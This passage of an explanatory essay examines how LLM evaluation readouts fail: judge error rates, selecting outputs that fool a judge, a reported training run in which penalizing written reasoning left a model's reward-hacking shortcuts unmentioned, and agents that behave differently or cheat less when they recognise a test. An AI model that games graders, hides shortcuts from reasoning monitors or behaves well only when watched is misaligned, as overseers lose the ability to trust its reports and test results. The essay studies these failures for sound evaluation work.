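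The check covered only 102 responses, so the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. The judge labelled half of the responses corrupted and was right about 50 of those 51, but corrupted text is presumably the easiest kind to recognize. On the other 51 responses, the published precision figures imply 46 correct labels, or 90%. The judge was wrong about four of the 25 responses it labelled normal.

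The study also used only one annotator, so the 94% can't be compared with how often two people would agree. The figures combine responses from the whole study, but correcting a measured gain requires separate error rates for the judge before and after steering. The two groups that matter most have only about 25 responses each, so splitting the sample further would leave too few to estimate those rates.

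The two studies are compatible, because it is much easier to tell a normal answer from gibberish or from one about weddings than to notice which of two similar answers broke one rule out of five. A judge that is reliable for one readout therefore needs a new check for the next, even if the judge's underlying model hasn't changed. Subjective objectives need the most care, because Wen and colleagues found that judges did relatively well on numbers and format but fell furthest behind people on style and on whether a response suited the situation. They also found that responses from stronger models were harder to judge, so a judge checked on an old model's outputs may do worse on a new model's.

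### When a readout becomes a training target

Selecting outputs with a readout also selects for the readout's mistakes. Suppose none of a model's attempts has the requested property, but a judge wrongly passes 10% of them. If the errors are independent, a program that makes 20 attempts and keeps one that passes will raise the score from 10% to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) without improving the outputs.

Training can do the same thing more thoroughly, because a model rewarded for fooling the readout learns to do it again. The model that printed required words in bold and ignored the flower-shop problem had learned to satisfy a rule this way. A developer can also unintentionally train the model to hide the evidence that a readout relies on.

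Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

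During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures imply that shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The word count therefore exaggerated even the decline in mentioned shortcuts.

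In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop, though it comes from one pair of small runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which may have come from continued training. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

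A second measure that was not used in training gives some protection against misleading scores. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit on their retrained models, and it showed that one gain existed only on the test. Once developers choose between models by their audit results, however, they are optimizing for the audit too.

### Models that recognize the test

Even a perfectly accurate measurement covers only how a model behaved during the test. If the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the score may not apply to ordinary use.

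Hsu and Arnesen's (2026) OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models had lower success rates in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking.

Telling the agents what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, so recognizing the test didn't seem to cause the gap between tests and real use by itself. That gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent might take a locked file for a test of persistence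 and look for a way around it.

Claude Fable 5.2 did respond to a similar cue. In November 2026, peralice placed it in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result is tentative because peralice tested only one environment, within days of the model's release. It may also fit OpenAI's finding, because the added line mentioned behaviour, which partly revealed what the test measured.

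The cue would also have distorted a comparison between the two versions. The newer model cheats 46 points less often than the older one with the line in the prompt, but only 23 points less often without it. To measure how much a change in training improved behaviour, testers should therefore run both models with and without such cues and check whether the improvement holds in both conditions.

Fable 5.2's good behaviour also depended on the kind of task. It cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's own set of traps, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. But it still exploited accidental flaws in the grading of a programming task. If a model can tell that a task is a trap, the test may mostly measure how well it recognises traps.

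Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. But real use has no answer key, so monitoring still depends on a readout, with all the errors a judge can make.

### Showing that a score measures the objective

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires, since they can't observe a trait such as agreeableness directly. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it reflects what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to ability benchmarks. Users care about whether a model can do mathematics, and its score on one set of problems is imperfect evidence of that.

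Combining several measures helps if their errors differ, but Kearns also shows how agreement can mislead. When researchers extract a common factor from many benchmark scores, that factor often reflects model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Measures of control could also share a hidden cause. For example, three measures of formality might agree because they all respond to long words.

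To rule this out, a tester needs texts on which a valid measure and a flawed one would give different results. For the formal email, editors could write three versions of each of 100 messages: one more formal, one longer but no more formal, and one with the formal version's words scrambled. The formality score should rise for the first and stay level for the second. The third should fail the test as a whole, but the part-of-speech formula ignores word order and would score it nearly the same as the formal version. A tester who uses that formula therefore also needs a readout for coherence.

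The next step is to measure the readout's errors on the model's real outputs, separately with and without the control input. Several people should label the outputs without knowing which were produced with the control input. If the readout wrongly flags about 10% of the texts that lack the property, 200 such texts in each condition are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. Gao's check, which used one annotator and 102 responses in total, falls well short of this.

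Finally, the score should predict something outside the test. For the email, that could be whether senders use the rewrite without further changes, or whether recipients find its tone appropriate. For an agent, it could be whether it makes the same decisions in real use as in the test. Hsu and Arnesen made this comparison, and OpenAI has begun to track it. Outsiders can seldom check this, because companies keep their internal tests and usage data private. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce's staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
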